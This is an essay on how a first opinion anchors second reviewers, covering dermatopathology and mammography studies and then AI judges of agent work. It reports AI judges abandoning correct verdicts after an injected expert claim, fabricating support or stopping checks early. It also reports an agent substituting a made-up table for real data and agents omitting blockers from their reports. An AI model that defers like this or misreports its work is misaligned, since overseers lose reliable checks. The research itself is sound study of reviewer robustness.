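A randomised experiment can separate the influence of a first opinion from differences between clinics. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) reports one led by Elmore, a professor of medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles. In it, 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin diseases from tissue samples, each sorted 18 biopsies of moles and similar growths into five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma.

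At least a year later, the participants examined the same 18 biopsies again. This time they also saw another specialist's diagnosis for some of the cases, chosen at random. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The diagnoses were real and made by qualified specialists, but each was more or less severe than the participant's own diagnosis from the first round, so any move towards it was a move away from what the participant had concluded without help.

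Pathologists often change their minds about difficult biopsies even without seeing another opinion, so the trial compared the changes they made after seeing one with those in the control cases. The participants gave 5,322 diagnoses. They were 1.52 times as likely to switch to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to switch to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). Some participants abandoned a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one.

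MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that 31% of the participants had said beforehand that first opinions did not influence them. Their diagnoses still moved in a less severe direction about as much as everyone else's. After seeing a first opinion, they were 1.29 times as likely to move to a more severe class, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted some influence, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Asking reviewers whether they can set aside a first opinion is therefore a poor way to find out whether they can.

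The influence these figures measure is not always harmful, since a contrary diagnosis can correct a pathologist who was wrong the first time. Pathologists in the trial never saw a first diagnosis that matched their own, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a first opinion changes a second one in ordinary practice, where many would match. The biopsies were also unusually hard to classify. In a University of Washington account of the trial, Kerr, one of the researchers, suggested that this was why the effects were so large, but added that difficult diagnoses "are exactly when second opinions are most important".

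A pathologist can reasonably move towards a colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague is a trained specialist who has studied the same tissue and their conclusion is evidence about what it shows. But a sensible diagnosis reached this way can still be a poor check on whether the first was right, and it is a mistake to treat the agreement as two separate opinions. If a second pathologist says "melanoma" partly because the first one did, a patient who gives both diagnoses full weight is counting the first one twice.

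### Treatment advice, rank and politeness

Doctors also give second opinions on how to treat a known condition. In *Do First Opinions Affect Second Opinions?*, Vashitz, Pliskin and colleagues (2012) presented eight hypothetical cases to 172 orthopaedic surgeons and 160 neurologists in Israel, and told some of them what another physician had recommended. When that physician had suggested an intervention, the surgeons who knew this had about 1.44 times the odds of favouring more interventional treatment, compared with surgeons who had not been told. The effect appeared in four of the eight cases.

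Among neurologists the corresponding figure was 1.09 (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.46), which was not statistically significant. The data do not show that neurologists are unaffected, because they are compatible with both no influence and an influence as large as the surgeons'. The physicians were also a convenience sample answering questionnaires. Within each specialty, more experienced physicians gave much the same answers as less experienced ones.

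A second reader's experience relative to the first reader's may matter more than experience in general. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, analysed 83,265 sets of mammograms from a Scottish service with 11 readers. The software initially hid the first reader's opinion, but second readers could choose to see it, along with the first reader's name. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. The correlation between agreement and the difference in experience (second reader's minus first reader's) was −0.395.

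De Vries and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa does not depend on which reader comes first, so two readers who judged similar images independently should agree about equally whichever of them read first. But for four of the ten readers who could be tested, average agreement with the same partners differed significantly between reading first and reading second. This is hard to explain without some influence from the first opinion, although the records don't show which second readers had looked at it.

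A second reviewer may also disagree without saying so. *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reviews cases in which cancer patients ask for another doctor's view. One study in the review interviewed 26 Dutch cancer and blood specialists, who avoided reporting minor disagreements to protect their relationships with the referring doctors. When the two opinions matched, they also felt constrained by the risk of reducing a patient's hope. Here the first opinion changed what the second doctor reported, even though it may not have changed what the doctor thought. If second doctors recorded their opinions before seeing the first, they would still face social pressure to agree afterwards, but any change of mind would be visible.

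### The case for letting the second reader look

More than 60% of participants in Elmore's trial preferred to have the original report when giving a second opinion. Guo, a Mayo Clinic pathologist who commented on the trial for MDedge, warned that the original report may contain critical information and argued for deciding case by case whether to share it. A pathology report can include facts that are not visible in the tissue, and a second pathologist who lacks them may make a worse diagnosis for reasons unrelated to anchoring.

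This objection is strongest when the second reader must receive either the whole report or none of it. A clinic could pass on the patient's history and withhold the diagnosis, provided that someone can separate the two. Elmore recommended only that pathologists examine the tissue without the first report "at least initially", which would still let them read it before giving a final answer.

De Vries and colleagues suggest also using unblinded reading for training. A newly qualified reader can learn from seeing an experienced colleague's decision on each image. This may well be worth the loss of independence, but during training the service should regard the novice as a student, not as a full check on the first reader.

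The UK data also provide little evidence that unblinded reading misses many more cancers. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in detection between blinded and unblinded reading, and the rate of cancers diagnosed within three years of screening was about 2 per 1,000 women with either method. This fits their finding that English second readers did not defer to clearances, because a second reader can catch a cancer the first reader missed only by overruling a clearance. In Scotland, reader pairs who agreed more often did not find significantly fewer cancers. This evidence is weaker because de Vries and colleagues had too few cases to analyse cancers diagnosed between screenings, and the detection rates of individual pairs varied widely by chance.

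Unblinded reading also saves work, which is attractive to a service with few arbiters. In Scotland, a pair of readers with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. This lower workload is a benefit only if the missing disagreements would not have improved the final decisions, since a reader who copied every decision would save the arbiters even more time. The Dutch figures suggest that some disagreements would have helped, because unblinded reading there came with more missed cancers, although it also came with fewer false alarms.

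### When the first opinion comes from an AI

Screening services have begun to use AI to help read mammograms. This makes the effect of a first opinion easier to study, because researchers can control when a reader sees the AI's opinion and whether it is correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

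When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists classified only 19.8% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The effect is far stronger than in the English screening records, but the measures differ. The experiment isolated cases in which the first opinion was definitely wrong, immediately after a demonstration that it was reliable. The English figures cover all first opinions, most of which were right.

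An AI tool can mislead a reader as much by missing a cancer as by raising a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a 2026 experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images, so the readers seem to have inspected them a little less closely.

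False alarms from the same tool did not mislead readers in this way. When the AI marked a harmless area, the proportion of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool scored each mark out of 100 and marked areas with scores as low as 10, so readers may have found a low score reassuring. All the readers did the unaided round first, so practice could also have contributed. Still, the result is the opposite of the English pattern, in which second readers followed alarms. Whether an opinion sways readers toward flagging or clearing a case seems to depend on how the system presents it and on what happens after the reader agrees.

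Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan made the most direct comparison of showing the AI's opinion before or after the reader's own. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the wrong recommendation before making their own decision followed it in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180). When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct first reading for it in 33.9% (61 of 180).

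Waiting to show the AI's opinion therefore made almost no difference to the final answers, but it preserved the first reading, so the researchers could tell that the radiologist had been right before seeing the AI's advice. A service that records only the final decision would lose this information. This is one reason staged disclosure usually requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the verdict. Heatmaps that highlighted the parts of the image behind the AI's recommendation cut both error rates to about 17%. The experiment had six readers and far more AI errors than a working system would make, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen in clinics.

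A reader's own earlier answer can also anchor a second reading. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reread mammograms while seeing both the AI's result and the category they had chosen four weeks earlier. The study describes the outcome as reassessment in an "anchored AI-assisted setting" and distinguishes it from an independent reading with AI. Recording a first judgment before seeing the AI's result keeps the AI from influencing that judgment, but the reader may then defend it or, as in Milan, abandon a correct one.

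*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared estimates pathologists made alone with those they made after seeing an AI's estimate. They gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, and more when they were short of time. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

Readers may be more willing to challenge an AI than a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high after an AI's reading as after a radiologist's, adjusting for whether the first reading was right. Most of this advantage came from rejecting the AI's false alarms. Some of these may have been easier to reject than a human reader's mistakes, since second readers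 dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, benign calcium deposits but 21% of those about benign masses.

Telling the second reader whether the first opinion came from an AI or a person also helped. Second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. But across the whole experiment, they left 201 of 394 false alarms and 32 of 52 missed cancers uncorrected. Every second reader saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show how many of these errors they would have made without seeing them. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, which makes the AI.

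A verdict can also influence a reader before the reader opens the image. In a nationwide German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the list of waiting examinations showed which ones the AI had labelled "normal". Some radiologists read all of these with the AI-supported software and then switched to other software for the rest. The AI's label therefore influenced which cases went into each group, and the researchers had to change their analysis. Deleting the first verdict from a report may not be enough to blind a reviewer, because the file's name, its place in a queue or the choice of reviewer may also reveal it.

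Researchers haven't settled on the best time to show AI advice. In 2025, RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* described ongoing experiments that compared showing it as soon as the reader opens a case with showing it only on request. The second option resembles the Scottish system, in which the second reader could choose to see the first opinion. It leaves the decision to readers, who are poor judges of how much an opinion will influence them.

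### Cancers that neither reader can see

Even perfectly blinded readers see the same mammogram. If dense tissue hides a tumour, two careful readers will both clear the woman without misreading the image. The mammogram is then misleading evidence, so Dietrich and List's ceiling on a jury's accuracy applies here too.

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, give a rough idea of how many cancers double reading misses. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram, but both readers missed them or an arbiter wrongly dismissed them. Others were present but not visible, or developed later. A better reading could have caught only the first group, so the overall rate of interval cancers is an upper limit on the improvement that more readers, or more independent ones, could achieve.

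According to HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), a randomised trial of nearly 106,000 women recorded 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women with standard double reading and 1.55 with AI support, which was no worse by the trial's criterion. An AI may detect patterns that people overlook, but it uses the same image, so it can't detect a tumour that left no trace there.

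A similar number of cancers go undetected at screening when the second reader is blinded. In the Dutch series that Coolen and colleagues followed, every second reader was blinded to the first reader's opinion, and doctors still diagnosed 162 interval cancers, or 1.6 per 1,000 screenings. Of the 250 known cancers that the first reader had not recalled, the second reader found 82, about a third. Another six were found because the person who took the images flagged something and a supervising radiologist looked again. The remaining 162 were the interval cancers, some of which no reader could have seen.

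Biopsy slides can pose a similar problem, because the tissue may be ambiguous even when all of it is available. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* compared ways of obtaining second and third opinions on 240 skin lesions. Errors were least common when all the reviewers were specialists and every lesion received a second opinion. But none of the strategies did much to reduce disagreement about early melanomas that were confined to the top layer of skin or had only just begun to invade deeper tissue. Experts may lack a reliable way to classify some of these lesions from a slide, even when they review it separately.

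Screening programmes can tolerate many false alarms because a recall leads to new evidence. About four in five of the recalled women in England did not have cancer, and further images or a tissue sample could show this before any treatment. A woman who is wrongly cleared gets no such tests, so a tumour that is invisible on the mammogram usually goes undetected until it causes symptoms or appears at the next screening.

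## How AI reviewers respond to a verdict they are given

An AI reviewer with tools can query a database, open files or run a program, so it should have less need to rely on someone else's verdict than a radiologist, who can only look at the same image again. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an AI reviewer resists an incorrect first verdict.

Four language models acted as judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge received the full log of another AI agent's work on a task, along with tools for inspecting the result, and had to decide whether the agent had completed the task. The roughly 980 attempts came from five datasets covering software repairs, work in a computer terminal, databases, file organisation and web research. Automatic checks had already established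 which attempts succeeded.

Each judge assessed every attempt three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. It then assessed the attempt three more times with a sentence added to its instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's verdict. The main measure is the harmful flip rate, the share of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after the sentence was added.

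Brown and colleagues report that the sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Their counts across all five datasets give 38% for Opus, 28% for GPT-OSS, 24% for Qwen and 11% for Sonnet. For individual pairs of judge and dataset, the rate ranged from 3% (Sonnet on software repairs) to 77% (Qwen on databases, 36 of 47 verdicts). Sonnet had produced the attempts in the software and terminal datasets, so a preference for its own work may have made it less likely to change its verdicts there.

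Opus was the most accurate judge without the sentence, at 76.3%, but also the most easily swayed. If it had seen the sentence only in cases where the sentence was false, its accuracy would have fallen to 47.0%, the lowest of the four judges. Sonnet's would have fallen from 74.7% to 66.8%. A company that picks its reviewer by accuracy alone could therefore choose one that is more easily swayed by a mistaken first verdict.

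A much weaker remark also flipped correct verdicts, 11% of them on average, compared with 31% for the expert's verdict when averaged in the same way. In this version, the speaker claimed no expertise, admitted "I only skimmed this quickly", and thought the agent might not have finished.

Suppose the second reviewer in the invoice case defers to the agent as often as Opus deferred to the expert, giving up 38% of its correct disagreements and 65% of its mistaken ones. It would then endorse about 112 false accusations per 1,000 cases instead of 81, and the probability of fraud when both agree would fall from 47% to 41%. If it deferred as little as the English mammogram readers did, that probability would fall only to 45%.

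### Who gave the verdict, and how firmly

Brown and colleagues tested which features of a note matter by giving Sonnet 138 failed attempts and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, depending on the dataset. Sonnet marked the errors it found in each attempt, then did so again with a note about them. The table shows the percentage of initially unmarked errors that Sonnet marked as present the second time.

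| Feature varied | Version of the note | Unmarked errors added |
|---|---|---|
| Claim or request | States that the errors are present | 46–65% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source named | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
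| Position | In the judge's instructions | 77% |
| | In a user's message after the log | 66% |
| | Inside the log, as a message from the agent | 43% |

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as unrelated text of the same length. The effect came from the claim itself, and was larger when the claim was confident and came from an authority. These figures measure how much the notes influenced the reviews, not whether they did harm. The attempts had all failed, and there was no answer key for the individual errors, so some of the errors that Sonnet added may have been real.

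An agent that identifies itself as an AI may influence a reviewer less than a human expert would. But an earlier AI judge's opinion still had a substantial effect, and an agent consulting a reviewer can easily make its own opinion sound more certain by leaving out a "possibly" when it summarises.

Models also give more weight to authority when diagnosing medical cases. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that somebody favoured a particular diagnosis, which was wrong. Every model was less accurate, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points, when the opinion was attributed to experienced clinicians rather than to neighbours with no medical training. The two messages also differed in other wording. When the researchers changed only the source in a check on one model, GPT-5-mini, accuracy was still lower with the clinicians (64.9% against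 71.8%).

When a prompt described the opinions of five clinicians, the models' accuracy also rose with the number who supported the correct diagnosis, even if the majority opinion stayed the same. These opinions added no clinical findings. A consulting agent that writes "three other instances agree" might influence a reviewer in the same way, although the instances may all have read the same nine ledger lines.

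### False accusations and false reassurance

Brown and colleagues also found that, on four of the five datasets, false claims of failure led judges to reject good work more often than false claims of success led them to approve bad work. On databases, false claims of failure overturned 61% of correct verdicts, compared with 34% for false claims of success. The figures were 50% and 18% on file organisation, 53% and 14% on web research, and 28% and 5% on terminal work. The pattern was reversed on software repairs, at 21% and 36%.

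This suggests, but doesn't prove, that a reviewer may be especially vulnerable to a mistaken accusation. A task fails if the agent misses a single requirement, so a judge told that the work is incomplete has many places to look for a fault. A reviewer told that somebody committed fraud has more to establish, because fraud usually requires several things to be true at once, including that the person meant to deceive.

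Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false assurances did more harm than false alarms. They asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code, accompanied by notes that supposedly came from an analysis program. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. In a planned replication, assurances swayed six of seven new models more easily than alarms did.

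One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. This may be because an alarm about a particular line gives the model something to look for, and it usually finds the check that is supposedly missing, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it had been able to spot most of the false assurances but had not checked them.

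The two studies' results may differ because of how specific the claims were. Liu and Gao's alarms concerned particular operations in the code, while Brown and colleagues' expert only said that some requirements were unmet, which no single check can refute. The type of task may matter too, since the one dataset in Brown and colleagues' study that showed the opposite result also consisted of code. Neither study varied specificity alone. If specificity explains the difference, it would be safer to give a reviewer with access to the contract folder the claim "there is no contract for these nine payments" than "this is fraud".

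A first verdict can also make a reviewer more suspicious without making it better at telling flawed code from sound code. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 flawed functions and their 435 repaired versions, and told the models that an automated analysis had marked each one "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 28 percentage points more of the flawed functions when the label was "VULNERABLE" than when it was "SAFE", but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the repaired ones. When a label raises both figures by about the same amount, the extra agreement is almost no evidence of whether the code is flawed. Two models, GPT 5.2 and Mistral Small 3, moved against the label by about 9 points, so an observer can't safely correct for a first verdict by assuming that every reviewer leans towards it.

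### Finding the right answer and then abandoning it

A judge can endorse a false verdict in several ways. To tell them apart, Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Opus itself, compare the judge's log with and without the sentence and sort the harmful flips into three types.

In over-trust, the judge investigates much as before and reaches the right conclusion, but then reverses it to match the expert. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements. It noted that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

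Some judges fabricated support for the expert's verdict. One task called for three distinct, non-empty editing macros, and the agent supplied them. A judge that had been told the work was incomplete agreed and marked the agent down because two of the macros were trivial, although the task did not require nontrivial ones.

The remaining judges stopped checking too early. In one case, an agent that was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees had instead made up a table of 12. Without the sentence saying the work was complete, the judge counted the records in the real tables, discovered the substitution and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With the sentence, it stopped at the invented table and gave the work 95.

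Over-trust accounted for 67% of harmful flips in Sonnet and 75% in Opus. The two other judges more often fabricated support or stopped early. Three people who classified 97 of the flips also found that over-trust was the most common type. They labeled 9 as fabrication, while the models labeled 26 that way, so the reported share of fabrication is probably too high.

The two Claude judges flipped more often in runs where they took more steps to investigate, with correlations of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet. The other two judges flipped less often in longer runs. The correlations don't show that investigating made the Claude judges worse, because nobody assigned the number of steps. A difficult case, or a conflict between the evidence and the expert's verdict, could have led to both more checking and more flips. Still, a long list of completed checks doesn't guarantee that the judge based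 its final verdict on them.

When a reviewer defers to the verdict it was given, its log may still contain the correct finding. A consulting agent that receives only the reviewer's final message would not see that finding, so the second opinion would look like confirmation even though the reviewer had found evidence against the accusation.

### Warnings and their cost

Brown and colleagues tried four ways of making Sonnet more resistant. They also counted helpful flips, in which the expert's verdict moved the judge from a wrong answer to the right one.

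| Measure | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past mistakes | 8% | 13% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass to overturn unsupported findings of failure | 16% | 29% |

The warning worked best, but the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see. It also prevented more than half of the helpful corrections. The starting rates differ from those in the main experiment, where Sonnet's overall counts give 11% and 33%. The changes are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

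Warnings have been less dependable in other experiments. In Liu and Gao's study, describing assurances as claims to be verified raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the code they first used. On new code, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could have been chance. Having the model verify each claim in a separate step was more dependable. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy when given false assurances from 54% to 66%, though a second model's gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Making the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes helped it use true notes but did little against false assurances.

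*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from values below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4.1 and one text, telling the model to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the drop, and requiring step-by-step analysis made it larger. The paper recommends leaving irrelevant scores out of the prompt wherever possible.

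### Should the reviewer see the first verdict?

Brown and colleagues argue against simply hiding earlier verdicts. They want reviewers to be calibrated, meaning that they credit a stated verdict only when their own investigation confirms it. A first verdict can draw attention to something the reviewer missed. In one of their examples, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked access to the list. Without an expert's verdict, the judge assumed that the claim was true. After being told the expert's verdict, that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, which didn't list the film.

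Across the four judges, 33% of the helpful flips came from better investigation, 38% from a new reading of evidence the judge already had, and 29% from deference that happened to be right. If Sonnet's corrections followed a similar pattern, the expert's verdict led it to new evidence in only about one in ten of the cases it had originally got wrong. Asking a judge to check a particular point might also lead it to new evidence, with less pressure to agree, but Brown and colleagues did not test this.

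The warning also did more good than harm in their experiment, even though it prevented some corrections. Suppose a judge is right in 75 of 100 cases without seeing the expert's verdict. At the rates in the table, a judge who saw it would change about 14 correct verdicts to wrong ones and about 8 wrong verdicts to correct ones. With the warning, those numbers would fall to about 4 and 3.

This balance depends on an unusual design in which the expert always contradicted the judge, and so was right only when the judge was wrong, in about a quarter of cases. Real first reviewers are often more accurate. If the flip rates stayed the same and the two reviewers' errors were independent, showing the first verdict without a warning would improve the second reviewer's accuracy once the first reviewer was right more than about 64% of the time.

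Other experiments confirm that a good first opinion can help. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave AI judges notes such as a claim that 90% of developers preferred one program's style. The judges became more accurate when the note favoured the better program and less accurate when it favoured the worse one. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and suggested next steps for 61 published cases. An expert list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while a list without the correct diagnosis lowered it by 5.4. Some of the improvement probably came from copying, since the expert list contained the answer.

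Lopez and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that calibration is possible. In the three models they tested, stating that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists and preserved the benefit of expert ones. A consulting agent could similarly report how sure it is. This assumes that the agent can judge its own certainty well, which may not be true of an agent that has convinced itself of an accusation.

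A reviewer that takes the first verdict into account does not give a separate opinion, even if it is well calibrated. The same was true of the pathologists who saw a colleague's diagnosis. The case for calibration is strongest when the reviewer makes the final decision and nobody will combine its verdict with the first. When the purpose is to find out whether someone else would reach the same conclusion, the reviewer has to reach its own before seeing the agent's verdict.

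### From checking tasks to judging wrongdoing

None of these experiments asked an AI reviewer whether a person had committed fraud. The closest is a second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, which used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw no earlier label. It corrected 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label and described the case as a repeat attempt.

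The researchers supplied a false label for the 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the false label in 17 of the 167 cases it had got right without one. A warning to disregard the earlier label helped here. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was shown. The result was the opposite on the scoring task, so a company has good reason to test any warning on the kind of case it will be used for.

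Deciding whether a message breaks a written rule is much simpler than deciding whether a manager is stealing, because the message contains most of what a reviewer needs. Brown and colleagues' judges could count the 200 migrated records, but no query of the ledger and mailbox will reveal why the manager wanted the old ones deleted. A reviewer might defer more in that case, because it has no decisive evidence against the accusation. Deferring might also be more reasonable if the agent has seen things that the reviewer has not. Brown and colleagues suspect that judges are less likely to change their verdicts when they can run a decisive test, but they did not measure this directly, and their results are mixed. Sonnet almost never gave way on software repairs, which come with such tests, while Opus gave up 37% of its correct verdicts there, nearly the same share as on file organisation.

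## What the agent's summary selects and suggests

Hiding the first verdict achieves little if the rest of the case file points to the same conclusion. A reviewer who reads about a missing contract and then about an instruction to delete records can guess what the agent suspects. Framing can have this effect even when every statement in the file is true.

### Two accurate summaries of one record

Some extra detail in the invoice case shows how this works. Suppose the source record contains all the facts in the table below. An agent could draw on it to write this summary, which suggests fraud:

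> One manager approved nine payments to a supplier that has no contract in the finance folder. Each payment was just under $10,000, the limit above which a second manager must sign. The manager who approved them has since told staff to delete the supplier's old records.

It could also write this one, which suggests an emergency purchase that nobody got round to documenting:

> Two days after a burst pipe flooded the warehouse, the company began paying a supplier for pumping and repairs. The invoices match the nine payments. The finance folder has no contract for this supplier, but it has none for sixty others either.

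| Fact in the source record | Fraud summary | Emergency summary |
|---|---|---|
| The finance folder has no contract for the supplier | Included | Included |
| One manager approved all nine payments | Included | Left out |
| Each payment was just under the limit for a second signature | Included | Left out |
| The manager told staff to delete the supplier's old records | Included | Left out |
| The payments began two days after a flood | Left out | Included |
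| The invoices are for pumping and repairs, and match the payments | Left out | Included |
| Sixty other suppliers have no contract in the folder | Left out | Included |
| The company changed its accounting software a week before the manager's message | Left out | Left out |
| The agent could not open the legal department's system | Left out | Left out |

Neither summary contains a false statement, and the full list doesn't settle the case. A dishonest manager could use a real flood as cover, and an honest one in a hurry could split a large repair bill to avoid waiting for a signature. But someone who read only the first summary would probably want an investigation, while someone who read only the second might wonder why the agent had asked.

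Omission accounts for most of the difference, but a summary that included every fact could still favor one interpretation through its order and wording. The change of software sounds like an excuse if it comes after the deletion message, but if it comes first, the message sounds like housekeeping. "Told staff to delete" and "asked staff to clear out" could describe the same email. Asking "Was this fraud or a bookkeeping error?" also excludes a third possibility, such as an emergency purchase.

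A careful reviewer can undo much of this by rearranging the facts, replacing a loaded word or rejecting the choice the question offers, because everything they need is in front of them. Omission is harder to correct because the reviewer must notice that something is missing. For example, nothing in the fraud summary would prompt them to ask how many other suppliers lack a contract.

That one fact can greatly change how strongly a missing contract suggests a sham. Suppose that 1% of suppliers are shams, and that a sham supplier never has a contract in the folder. If 60 in every 200 honest suppliers also lack one, a missing contract raises the probability of a sham from 1% to about 3%. If only 1 in 200 honest suppliers lacks one, the probability rises to about 67%.

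The locked legal system also matters because the contract may be there, but both summaries leave it out. AI agents sometimes fail to report such obstacles. In a section on what it calls "blocker deception", OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that in two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra had. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The tests concerned agents' accounts of their own tasks, so they don't show how often an agent would leave an obstacle out of an accusation. If an agent did, the reviewer couldn't tell whether there was no contract or the agent had been unable to look where it might be.

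### People who hear one side

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) tested whether people who know that an account is one-sided allow for it, using six simplified legal cases. In one case, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing after he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest.

All participants read a neutral background paragraph. Some then read one side's arguments, while others, called jurors, read both sides' arguments and voted. Those who read one side predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. In every case, the researchers reminded them that the jurors had more information than they did.

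In the first experiment, with 137 students, those who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors themselves predicted 11.3. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver longer arguments as trial lawyers would, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9.

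Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who had heard only one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, at 10.4 votes compared with 11.1 in the first experiment and 7.9 compared with 8.6 in the filmed one. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had more to be unsure about. The one-sided readers' predictions were no more accurate than the jurors', and the students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments made less accurate predictions.

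Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how well the available information fits together. One side's arguments form a coherent story, which the other side's arguments would contradict. If this also applies to a reviewer reading a case file, a confident second opinion may partly reflect how well the contents of the file fit together.

This test was mild in one respect, because the arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background paragraph. Readers who saw only one side could have worked out much of the other side's case. By contrast, a reviewer with the fraud summary doesn't know about the flood and may not know that anything is missing. But the participants were students predicting votes, and an experienced compliance officer may be better at imagining an innocent explanation.

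The order in which jurors read the plaintiff's and defendant's arguments made no reliable difference to their answers. This suggests that leaving out one side matters more than putting it second, although order could matter more in a long file than in these short cases. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. A company also has most reason to want a second opinion in close cases like these.

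Asking students to consider the arguments they had not seen removed much of the bias. In the last experiment, half of 149 students first rated whether they expected those arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The two one-sided groups differed by 2.7 votes among these students and by 7.1 among the others. On average, the students who gave ratings expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. The bias therefore seems to have come less from a low opinion of the other side than from failing to think about it.

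A reviewer of the invoice file could similarly rate how strong the manager's explanation is likely to be. This would take almost no effort and might make the reviewer more cautious. But the rating could not supply the missing facts, and a reviewer who imagined a weak explanation might become more convinced of fraud.

### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

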